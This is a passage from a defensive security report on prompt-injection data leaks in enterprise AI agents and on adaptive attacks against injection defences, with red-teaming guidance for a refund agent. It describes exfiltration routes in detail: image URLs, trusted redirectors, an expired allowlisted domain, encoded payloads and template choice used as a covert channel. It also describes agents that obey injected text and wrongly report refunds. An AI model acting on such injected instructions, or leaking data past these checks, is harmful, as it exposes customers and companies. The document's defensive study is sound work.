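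Ravia traces the flaw to what the researchers call an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an outsider makes the model use data that the outsider has no right to access. Fixing one link format doesn't address that problem. The reader lists used in information-flow control would address it if the system treated loading an image as sending a message, because the attacker's server isn't a permitted reader of the company's files.

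### More leaks through trusted Microsoft services

On 3 December 2026, Aim's research team, now called Cato AI Labs and part of the network company Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Like EchoLeak, each starts with an email that the victim does not have to open. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran.

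Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) explains that in the image attack, the request reached the attacker through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing was already on the list of permitted image sites that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft had closed the route through Teams, but data could still leave through another trusted service.

Microsoft fixed the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no affected customers. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Their complaint is fair, even though Cato sells security products, because two attacks it disclosed 18 months apart both relied on a trusted site that forwards requests.

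In June 2026, the security company Varonis found a related problem in the enterprise version of Copilot. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a one-click attack that combined prompt injection with two older kinds of web flaw, one of which made a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. The Next Web reports a severity score of 6.5, lower than EchoLeak's because the victim had to click.

An allowlist should therefore name exact addresses where possible, not every site under a company's domain. Before adding a site, even one with a well-known owner, someone should also check whether it fetches other addresses, redirects visitors or lets strangers read what it receives.

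### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

An attacker could exploit ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that Noma Security disclosed in September 2025, by putting instructions in a web form where members of the public register their interest in a product. The instructions had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce to process the new entry. The agent then gathered customer data and placed it in the address of an image.

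Salesforce's list of trusted sites should have blocked the image, but SecurityWeek reported that one domain on the list had expired, so anyone could register it. An attacker who bought the domain would have received the data at an address that Salesforce's policy allowed, because the list recorded only the domain's name and still included it after the owner let the registration lapse. Salesforce Ben quotes Noma's warning that this can happen with any protection based on a list of trusted domains.

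The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce recovered the domain and now stops Agentforce from sending output to any URL that isn't on its trusted list. Noma reported the flaw on 28 July, and Salesforce began enforcing the list on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*.

The new rule is also an allowlist, so someone still has to maintain it. Each entry needs a named owner, a reason and a review date. A scheduled job can check that the company, or a supplier it trusts, still holds each domain. Deleting unused entries is safer still, since an unused domain is the most likely to lapse unnoticed.

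### The August 2026 Copilot attack

Ars Technica's *Microsoft Copilot reveals secret input that allowed it to be hacked* describes an attack by Varonis that stole passwords and other data after the victim clicked one link. The article names the product as Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, but Varonis' own account, *CoSnitch* (2026), says the flaw was in Copilot Personal, a separate product. Companies still had reason to worry because people can connect Copilot Personal to an inbox, a calendar and file storage that contain work data.

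An undocumented setting in Copilot's web address made Copilot run a prompt as soon as the page opened. Copilot treated this prompt as the user's own, so it searched the connected accounts. It then used its built-in web page reader to request an address containing the results. The researchers had learned of the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why such an attack was impossible.

Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis has no evidence that anyone exploited it. A network monitor might well have missed an attack, because the request looked like Copilot's usual requests to read web pages. The researchers had also encoded the stolen data, which helps it pass filters that scan for passwords.

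An agent that needs the web could have a narrower tool that fetches only addresses appearing in full in the user's request or in search results. The attacker's prompt could contain a complete address, but that address couldn't include data Copilot hadn't yet looked up. This would leave only a small leak, since an attacker could offer several complete addresses and learn something from which one the model chose.

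Other assistants have the same weakness. In the same week, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) described an attack in which xAI's assistant Grok sent users' data to an outside web address. The researcher had reported it in June, and it still worked in August. Filters missed the malicious instructions because the text was encrypted until Grok decrypted it.

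### Code sandboxes that should have no network

Many agents can write and run code, for instance to add up figures in a spreadsheet. The platform runs the code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of its systems. If network access is turned off, the code should be unable to send data out.

Microsoft's documentation said Copilot's sandbox blocked outbound traffic, but the block failed in one of the ReLeak attacks. That August, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) had reported another flaw, with a severity of 8.8, that could let a malicious document cause an escape from Copilot's network-isolated sandbox.

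Both findings concern Copilot and don't establish that the sandboxes in AgentCore, Foundry or Google's platform leak. But a customer who gives an agent a code tool on any of them relies on the same kind of promise, and should test it by running harmless code in the sandbox to try to contact a server the customer controls. The test should cover domain-name lookups as well as web requests, because a lookup can carry a few characters of data even when web traffic is blocked.

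The customer should also assume that the sandbox may fail, and give code only the data it needs. Code that totals refunds, for example, needs the column of amounts but not customers' names, passwords or access keys. Data can also leave in files, because a chart or document made in the sandbox can contain private data or an outside image and then be emailed to someone.

### Data-loss prevention and approved destinations

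Data-loss prevention (DLP) software scans outgoing data for sensitive content such as card numbers, or for files the company has labelled confidential. Microsoft Purview's DLP can inspect the values in an agent's tool calls and block calls that contain sensitive data.

Microsoft's post on tampered tools gives an example where checking a call's contents can help. A finance team's agent uses an outside service to verify suppliers' bank details. Someone changes the tool's description, and the agent starts attaching a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to each call. A destination allowlist lets the call through because the team has already approved the service. Microsoft can also alert a company when an agent contacts a new address, but this agent contacts only the approved service. Of these three controls, only the check on the call's contents might catch the leak.

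A filter that looks for recognisable patterns, such as card numbers, may miss a sentence about which suppliers the company hasn't paid. Encoding also hides patterns, as it did in the August attack. A stricter input format would be more reliable. If the gateway accepts only a supplier number and an account number, the agent has no field in which to put a summary.

DLP is even less effective for the shop's replies, because it detects what kind of data a message contains but not whose data it is. If the shop blocks all postal addresses, the agent can't confirm to Anna where her kettle is going, but allowing them means the agent can also send her Ben's address. The shop can block card numbers and passwords, which should never appear in a reply, but it needs other controls for everything else.

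### The refund agent's one open exit

The agent should reply only to the email address on the order. Code takes the address from the order record and sends the message, and the model can't add recipients, copies or attachments. The agent also must not be able to edit the address on the order, or an injection could make the agent change it before replying. This will inconvenience some honest customers, such as someone who has lost access to an old mailbox and has to ask an employee for help.

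Restricting an agent's messages to a fixed recipient doesn't prevent leaks if the messages can contain outside images. In *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) discusses an agent that could email its own user without approval. The messages could include outside images, so data could leak when the user opened a message. That data could include download links that gave access to files without a login.

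The shop should therefore send plain text. Many email programs make web addresses in plain text clickable, so code should also delete any web address the model writes. When a customer needs to track a parcel, a template can add the carrier's link, using the tracking number from the order record.

The agent doesn't need web or code tools. Without them, it contacts only a few services, such as the model, the gateway and the mail server, so its firewall can block all other connections. The agent should write any notes where only staff can read them, not in a field that appears on a customer's account page or in a supplier's shared spreadsheet.

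The table applies these settings to an agent that is following an attacker's instructions.

| What the agent tries | What stops it | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Emailing an outsider | Code takes the recipient from the order | The reply itself, if someone else can read that mailbox |
| Adding an image that carries data | Replies are plain text | Nothing by this route |
| Adding a link that carries data | Code deletes web addresses | The same data written as ordinary words |
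| Requesting a web page | The agent has no web tool, and the firewall refuses the destination | Data from any service that makes requests outside the shop's network |
| Hiding data in a parcel-tracking call | The call accepts only the tracking number on the order | Nothing the carrier doesn't already have |
| Telling one customer about another | The search returns only the verified customer's records | Details that staff have filed under the wrong customer |
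| Telling a customer what staff wrote about them | None of these settings | Anything in that customer's notes |

### Private data in a permitted reply

Fixing the recipient to the address on the order doesn't stop an attacker who is also a customer, because that address is the attacker's own. In that case, the restricted search protects other customers. If the search restriction fails, or if an employee has pasted Ben's complaint into Anna's order, a plain-text reply to a permitted address can include Ben's details. Labels would catch this only if the pasted text still carried Ben's label.

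The leak in the last row of the table is more likely. An order note might read "third broken item this year, possibly lying", or mention the amount below which staff don't investigate. The search can return the note because it belongs to that customer's record, and an injection can make the agent quote it. The shop should keep staff-only remarks in a field that the agent's search never returns. It should also assume that customers can obtain the agent's system instructions, and keep anything that would help a fraudster out of them.

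Fixed templates prevent the model from writing private data into a reply, but the choice of template can still carry information. With eight templates, each reply can convey up to three bits, because $2^3 = 8$. A 16-digit card number takes about 53 bits, since

$$\log_2 10^{16} \approx 53.2,$$

so an attacker could in theory extract one with 18 emails. A limit on replies per customer would slow this down. It is better to keep card numbers out of the agent's input altogether, and the shop can do so easily, because the refund tool needs only an order number and an amount.

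## Measuring protection against attackers who adapt

A rule that caps refunds at €50 applies the same way every time, but a filter or a well-trained model stops only a share of attacks, and that share depends heavily on who is attacking. Developers usually measure it with a fixed set of attacks that predate the defence. A defence that stops nearly all of those can still fail against someone who keeps revising an attack until it works.

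### AgentDojo and its fixed attacks

Most of the test results for FIDES, CaMeL and AttriGuard come from AgentDojo, released in 2024. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain how it works in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. Each test pairs an ordinary task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as copying calendar entries to an outside server. AgentDojo puts the attacker's text where an outsider could have written it, such as an email body. The agent then runs its usual loop with simulated tools. Afterwards, ordinary code checks the simulated inbox or bank account to determine whether the attacker's action took place.

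AgentDojo's way of scoring outcomes is more reliable than asking a language model to judge them, and researchers still use its tasks. The attack text is the weak part, because the standard attack is a single template that presents the attacker's goal as an important message from the user. A filter can score well by learning to recognise that template, without getting any better at detecting other attacks.

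Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, say that fixed attacks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. If a defence is tested on such a model with fixed attacks, the attack success rate will be near zero even if the defence is useless. For example, Ma and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the standard template in 99.7% of cases with no defence.

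In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li measured the effect of adaptation across 21 scenarios, keeping the attackers, target models and scoring the same. When they counted only the attacker's first message, 0 to 1% of attacks succeeded. When the attacker, itself a language model, could read each response and try again for up to 15 rounds, 8.3 to 19.0% succeeded. The target treated each round as a new conversation, so only the attacker learned from the failures. A refund agent that starts a new session for every email has the same disadvantage.

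### Twelve defences that had looked strong

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that bypassed all eight defences tested, with success rates above 50%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) describes attacks on 12 defences against injection and jailbreaking. Original evaluations of most of the 12 reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

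Nasr and colleagues mainly used automated loops to attack the defences. In one, a language model proposes changes to an attack, a program tries each version on the defended system, and the next round starts from the best versions. In another, the attacking model is retrained on its successes. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

The tested version of spotlighting, which put markers around text instead of encoding it as Microsoft does, let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four injection filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the texts that got past the filters looked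 like routine business notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of legitimate text.

MELON, another of the 12, runs the agent twice and compares the tool calls, as AttriGuard does. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON and 95% once the attacker knew how it worked. AttriGuard did much better against its own authors' adaptive attack, but that result won't be settled until other people have tried to break AttriGuard.

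On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively broke every one.

These results show that attackers can break the defences, but not how much it would cost a criminal. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and their search against the filters had access to each filter's confidence score. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. None of the 12 defences was a fixed rule on tool calls, so the study provides no evidence about the shop's €50 cap.

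### AutoDojo's weaker attacker

Ma and colleagues' *AutoDojo* gives the attacker much less help and also tests defences outside the model. The attacker doesn't know which defence is in place and learns only how often each injected text worked, which a thief could find out by counting incoming payments. Over six rounds, a language model reviews the earlier attempts, guesses why they failed and writes a new one. Each text also has to work across several user requests, since a real attacker wouldn't know what the user was about to ask.

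The table gives the results on 389 AgentDojo cases for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, the most vulnerable of the five main models. The last column is the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Tells the model not to obey tool results | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
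| Spotlighting | Puts markers around tool results | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Language model that deletes injected commands | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Rules on tool calls | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Plan for the task, with a model judging departures | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
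| CaMeL | Fixed program and data tracking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive values that came from untrusted text | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

Some adaptive rates are lower than the fixed ones because Ma and colleagues required the search to produce a new text, even when an old one worked better. A real attacker would use whichever text worked best, so the higher of the two rates is the relevant one.

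PIGuard most clearly shows the risk of testing only on a fixed attack, where it scored perfectly. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill that contained an injection. PIGuard removed the standard template, which was full of commands. The adaptive version was worded as ordinary billing details that named the attacker's account. PIGuard passed it unchanged, and the agent paid.

In a chart at the front of the paper, Progent is the only one of five apparently strong defences to withstand the adaptive attack. The full results are more favourable to outside controls, since CaMeL and ROPE also withstood it. Ma and colleagues call those two the most robust, though they are not neutral about ROPE, which some of them designed.

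The gap between filters and outside controls was widest on the tasks most like the refund agent's, where the user lets the text determine what the agent does. On these tasks, the adaptive attack succeeded 54.2% of the time against PIGuard and 8.3% of the time against Progent. Only four of the 57 tasks are of this kind, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Attacking the part that writes the rules

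Progent checks each tool call against rules, much as AgentCore Policy does, but a language model writes Progent's rules for each task and can loosen them as the agent works. An attacker who can't bypass the rule check might therefore manipulate the model that writes the rules.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent against an adaptive attack, which disguised the malicious action as a harmless, already approved step to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it. On average, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defence, 4.2% with Progent under the standard attack and 2.6% with Progent under the adaptive one.

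This is encouraging but weak evidence, as Narisetty and colleagues stress. They tested one hand-made attack on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with eight tasks in each of three areas. In one area, office work, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so that area adds only zeros to the averages. The disguise may also have made the attack less persuasive to the agent, in which case the 2.6% figure is due as much to a poor attack as to a good defence.

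The three repeat runs gave nearly identical results, but they reused the same cases with the model's randomness turned off. Their agreement shows that the experiment is reproducible, but not that the rates would hold on new cases. The messaging tests combine eight tasks with five attack goals, giving only 40 cases, so the drop from 10.8% to 4.2% is a difference of fewer than three successes per run.

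Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack from 45% to about 26%, and it made the agent use about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle.

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) more directly compares ways to choose the rules, using agents built on diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually refining a draft. No adaptive attack succeeded when the policy was fixed before the agent read any untrusted text. When a language model selected the policy, attacks succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios but in none of the other three areas. The shop's rules are safer than Progent's in this respect because people write them.

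*APEX* (2026) also sets its limits before any untrusted content arrives. A language model turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and where each value may come from, and APEX checks every action against that contract. It plants unique markers in untrusted text, in places that a legitimate action would never draw on. If a marker turns up in a tool call, the agent must have used text it shouldn't have.

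In tests by its own developers, APEX let through no attacks on five of six benchmarks, 0.56% of attacks on the sixth, and no adaptive attacks. The adaptive attack on ordinary tools was a version of AutoDojo limited to four rounds. It ranked candidate texts first by whether the agent still finished the user's task, then by whether the attack worked. An attacker who cared only about whether the attack worked might have found more effective texts.

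APEX also excludes harm that the user's own request permits. In its developers' example, a task authorises a reply to an email, and the attacker influences only what the reply says. They add that a contract can't fully express a task such as doing whatever an email asks. Both limits affect the refund agent, which writes replies and acts on customers' emails.

### Do controls outside the model beat filters?

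In AutoDojo's comparison, outside controls protected GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo clearly better than filters did. Against the more successful attack on each defence, every filter failed at least 15% of the time, while no outside control failed more than 8.2% of the time. The difference is less clear for other models and tasks.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack succeeded 9.0% of the time against DRIFT and 4.6% against PIGuard. DRIFT uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, so part of it works as a filter. On Claude Haiku 4.5, attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time with any defence or none, which leaves little difference between the defences to measure.

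Ma and colleagues also used AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks. On GPT-4o-mini, the stronger attack succeeded against Progent 15.2% of the time and against PIGuard 14.8%. Progent also cut task completion from 46.7% to 6.7%. ROPE let through at most 2.9% of attacks and kept completion at 43.3%. Ma and colleagues left out CaMeL because it would have needed extensive new policies.

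CaMeL did badly in APEX's tests on another benchmark, where attacks succeeded 10.75% of the time before adaptation and 26.25% after. No ready-made CaMeL policy existed for that benchmark, so APEX used one generated from the tools' descriptions. In a test of poisoned tool descriptions, a general-purpose rule engine called ClawGuard let through 39.6% of adaptive attacks, while a scanner that reads the descriptions let through 7.9%.

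The most direct counter-evidence comes from *INFUSE* (2026), which adapted Progent and the main idea of CaMeL to an agent that runs shell commands. Across five models, with 200 attack cases for each combination, neither control clearly reduced attack success, but a defence built into the model did. With samples of that size, the test could have missed a modest benefit, and the results apply only to these adaptations.

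In all of these failures, the rules weren't specific to the task. A shell can do almost anything, so it is hard to write a rule that allows the useful commands and blocks the harmful ones. CaMeL's generated policy and ClawGuard's general rules weren't written for the task at hand either. An outside control probably beats a filter when its rules cover the exact value the attacker needs to change, but may be no better otherwise. A refund tool is well suited to such rules because it has few inputs and the shop knows what each should be.

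Researchers have also spent far more effort on fooling models than on finding gaps in rules. Narisetty and colleagues propose that the next test should be an attack that uses only permitted actions. One example is issuing 200 refunds of €45 each to get around a cap on single refunds.

### How well current models resist unaided

The choice of outer defence would matter less if the model itself refused nearly every injection. Models have improved a great deal. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite their company's October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, in which attacks from a large public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But the testers replayed attacks that people had already written.

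Kurakin and colleagues then built a stronger attacker, a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes and a list of the best attempts, and each could test 20 texts on the target, for 320 in total. The target's outer defences were off. In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to trigger a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. The calls were harmless so that the test would measure whether the model follows instructions from the wrong source, separately from whether it recognises harm.

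With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the swarm succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon itself in 34% of scenarios. It succeeded in 90 to 99% of scenarios against three Gemini Flash models, and in 99% against the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash. The requests tested were harmless, and models might resist harmful ones more often, so 34% is not a reliable estimate of the shop's chance of paying a false refund. Outsiders may also find it harder to use Gemini as the attacker, because the researchers had turned off its safety classifiers.

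PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* covers more models and tests attacks with harmful goals, including data theft and ransomware, during long office tasks. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it benefits from high attack success rates, and it promotes the benchmark as having the highest rates against frontier models. Attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time on Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% on Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% on GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% on Claude Fable 5.2 and 15.2% on Muse Wonder. They succeeded half the time on Kimi K3.1 Pro and 91.4% of the time on Grok 4.5.

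The differences between the worst and best models are too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the best models is uncertain. PromptArmor gives margins of error of 2.9 points for Gemini 4 Argon and 3.8 for GPT-6 Astra, so their ranges overlap. All the percentages are consistent with 210 runs per model, probably 42 scenarios run five times each. Repeated runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way, so the true margins are probably wider.

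Gemini 4 Argon's results show how much a figure depends on the attacker.

| Test | Attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed competition attacks | People who had written them earlier | Under 1% for recent Gemini models |
| FrontierBreach | PromptArmor's collection of attacks | 4.3% |
| Agent swarm, up to 150 tries | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% or less |
| Agent swarm, up to 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon | 13% |
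| Agent swarm, up to 320 tries | Gemini 4 Argon | 34% |

The last three rows have the same target and differ only in the attacker's ability and patience. An unchanged model can therefore become less resistant after release as attackers get access to better models.

Averages can also hide a specific weakness. Jain and colleagues found similar overall attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. A company choosing a model for its refund agent learns little from overall rankings if the model is unusually vulnerable on that task.

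### Tests of products as sold

Most of these studies tested attacks on research code or bare models. Only two tested attacks on part of a commercial platform as customers would get it, and both parts were Google's.

Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro protected by Model Armor. They used Model Armor's scores to guide their search for attacks, and Google may have improved the filter since 2025. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's agent platform with all of its built-in defences on. Their attack succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries each, while an older open-source attack succeeded in 2. They used the open-weight GLM-5.3 as the attacking model, so their result is closer to what an ordinary criminal could achieve.

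Six in 80 is 7.5%, but with so few scenarios the true rate could be from about 3.5% to 15%. There was also no run with the built-in defences off, so it's impossible to tell how much of the resistance came from them rather than from the model.

None of these studies attacked Bedrock Guardrails, AgentCore Policy, Prompt Shields or Microsoft's release of FIDES. Amazon's gateway works on the same principle as the controls that did well in AutoDojo, so there is reason to expect it to resist adaptive attacks, but that doesn't replace a direct test. Customers can ask the provider for test results, including who wrote the attacks, whether the attackers knew the defence and how many attempts they had.

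### What no successes in 300 tries means

Suppose a provider reports that none of 300 attacks succeeded. If each attack has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 1\%.$$

The result therefore rules out rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence, but it is compatible with a rate of 1%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries has a

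$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

chance of at least one success. For the refund agent, 100 tries means 100 emails, a thousandth of its monthly traffic.

| Success rate per try | Tests without a success needed to rule out a higher rate | Chance of a success in 10 tries | In 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 299 | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1% | 10% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the success rate after repeated attempts can be higher or lower than independence would predict. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in coding tasks: 4.7% success after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have given 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The actual rates were lower probably because some scenarios were very hard to break, however often the attacker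 tried.

By contrast, the agent swarm's success rate against Gemini 4 Argon rose from 13% after 150 tries to 34% after 320, higher than the 26% or so expected if the tries had been independent. This is probably because the agents shared what they had learned, although with 100 scenarios chance could account for some of the difference.

The tests may also be less independent than they look. If someone writes 10 attacks and rewords each 30 times, a filter that recognises the 10 ideas will stop all 300. The result is closer to that of 10 tests than 300. No successes in 10 tests is compatible with a true attack success rate as high as 26%.

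This arithmetic doesn't apply to a fixed rule, because repeating a request that the gateway refuses doesn't improve the attacker's chances. But if the rule has a gap, such as a missing limit on repeated refunds, an attacker who finds it will succeed nearly every time. Testers should therefore try as many different ways to get the money as they can, rather than many versions of one request.

The arithmetic matters most for leaks, because a €50 cap does not limit them. Suppose an agent can read a company's whole customer list. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 independent tries had less than a 5% chance of getting that list, the company would need to run about 5,800 independent tests in which no attack succeeded.

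## Evaluating the agent before launch and monitoring it in service

Published attack success rates were measured on other people's agents, so the shop has to test its own. All three platforms have an evaluation service, but most of the scores measure how well an agent serves an honest customer, and a team could easily mistake a good score for evidence of security.

### What the evaluation services score

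Amazon's AgentCore Evaluations has 13 built-in evaluators, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026). Each uses a language model to score a trace, which is the record of an agent's steps. AWS's *class BuiltinEvaluator* lists evaluators for helpfulness, harmful content, the values in tool calls, and faithfulness, which is whether the agent's sources support its answer.

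Two of the other checks could mislead the shop. One measures whether the conversation met the user's goals, so it would count a dishonest customer's refund as a success. The other detects refusals, but refusing is the right response to an attack.

For some of its metrics, Google has a model write pass-or-fail tests for each case from the agent's instructions and tools. If the shop's instructions require a photograph, one of these tests may check for it. Other metrics check whether the agent chose the right tools and whether tool results support each claim in a reply. The check on claims, like any groundedness check, would accept a false statement planted in a policy document. The task-success metric relies partly on confirmations in the agent's own replies, according to Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA*, so an agent that wrongly reports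 a refund might pass. Google Cloud's *Manage evaluation metrics* lists no ready-made agent metric for prompt injection. Microsoft's risk and safety evaluations do cover it, along with harmful content.

Amazon and Google also let customers score traces with their own code. For the refund agent, code that checks the payment records is more reliable than a model judge.

### Where the red-team attacks come from

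Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Microsoft's red-teaming service rewrites a set of harmful requests using more than 20 methods, such as encoding them or reversing the letters. It can also write attacks based on the customer's list of forbidden actions.

Microsoft (2025) describes a test for indirect injection that pairs a harmless user request with an invented email or document, plants an attack in the text and delivers it through a mock tool. An evaluator then checks whether the agent carried out the attack.

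This is the right kind of test for the refund agent, but the service may not be able to run it. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* lists function tools and non-Azure tools as unsupported, so the service can't test a refund tool of either kind. The tests for leaks and forbidden actions are single-turn and in English. The mock tools only supply data, so they can't simulate a payment. The leak test looks for recognisable formats such as account numbers, so it would miss a staff note that calls a customer a possible liar. In cloud runs, Microsoft removes the attack text from the results, which protects staff from harmful material but makes failures harder to diagnose.

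Amazon's counterpart is an experimental feature of Strands, its open-source software for building agents. One model writes attacks tailored to the agent and adapts them during the conversation, and a second model judges the conversation and the tool calls. Strands Agents' *Red teaming quickstart* warns that the default attacking model may refuse to attack, which appears as an error. A run full of errors is therefore not a pass. Even for a completed run, Strands Agents cautions that "A PASS is evidence, not a guarantee."

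| Service | Source of attacks | Scorer | Attacks in tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent | Microsoft's attack set, plus attacks based on the customer's policies | Language models, with pattern matching for leaks | Yes, through mock tools |
| Strands red teaming | A model that adapts to the agent's replies | A language model | The customer has to plant them |
| AgentCore Evaluations | None; it scores the agent's traces | A language model or the customer's code | The customer has to plant them |
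| Google's evaluation service | None; the customer can give its simulated user a hostile role | A language model or the customer's code | The customer can plant them in a simulated tool response |

Customers can also pay for more thorough tests. AWS Security Agent runs penetration tests that adapt to the application, and Google's Mandiant consultants offer red teaming.

In *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found the open-source software behind Microsoft's service useful for running attacks at scale. But the association's researchers warn that testers also need to examine an agent's tools, permissions, memory and effects on other systems, as well as its responses.

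### A release test for the refund agent

The shop can build its own test from a copy of the agent, a fake payment system and invented customers. The test needs two sets of cases.

The harmless set might contain 500 old emails with the personal details replaced. It should include awkward ones, such as a complaint about two broken items or an email that asks the shop to ignore an earlier message.

The attack set might contain 200 cases, planted in emails, attachments, order notes and a policy document. Some should try to make the agent refund another customer's order or reveal that customer's details. Others should use only permitted actions, such as many small refunds, or a refund without the photograph. A few should ask for the agent's tool names and approval rules. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added this kind of disclosure to its list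 because it shows an attacker how the system is laid out.

The shop then runs both sets with the defences off and again with them on. Afterwards, code checks the fake payments and the outgoing mail. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Measure | Defences off | Defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless emails handled correctly, of 500 | 470 (94%) | 445 (89%) |
| Harmless tool calls blocked or held, of 2,000 | 0 | 40 (2%) |
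| Attacks that achieved their goal, of 200 | 24 (12%) | 2 (1%) |

Even without the defences, 88% of the attacks failed, because the model ignored the injected text. Turning the defences on reduced the number of successful attacks from 24 to two, so 99% failed.

The defences also reduce completed work by five percentage points. At 100,000 emails a month, employees would have to handle another 5,000, which would take more than 400 hours at five minutes each. The shop can find out which defence is responsible by turning them off one at a time. If removing the filter lets through one more small refund but restores 20 of the 25 lost emails, the filter should probably log what it detects instead of blocking it.

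If the model ignores an attack, it never sends the forbidden call, so the attack doesn't test the gateway. Testers should therefore also send forbidden calls directly to the gateway and the refund function: a refund one cent over the limit, a second refund on the same order, and a request with an optional field missing. All of these calls should fail every time. These tests would reveal a misspelled tool name in a forbid rule.

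The shop should decide before the test which results would stop the launch. One leak of another customer's details should be enough. If both successful attacks were €45 refunds for undamaged kettles, the shop might accept the risk, since its limits cap the loss.

### When to test again

AWS advises running a standard set of harmless and malicious cases at every configuration change or release. Its *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* adds scheduled scans and regular human-led exercises, because attackers' methods change even when the agent stays the same.

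| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| New model version, system instructions or filter setting | Everything |
| New tool, or a new description of an old one | Everything, plus forbidden calls to that tool |
| New document source | Attacks planted in it, and harmless emails that draw on it |
| New or edited policy rule | Forbidden calls to the gateway, and all the harmless emails |
| No change for three months | Everything, with some new attacks |

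Adding a tool calls for running the whole test, because the new tool can affect how the agent uses the others. Microsoft's updated taxonomy includes a malicious MCP server that overrides the behaviour of trusted servers.

Scores can also change when the agent hasn't. AWS keeps improving its built-in evaluators, according to AWS's *Evaluators*, and customers can't alter the evaluators' settings. The shop should keep a few dozen old traces and have the service rescore them whenever the agent's scores shift. If the old traces also get different scores, the evaluator has probably changed.

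### Traces and logs

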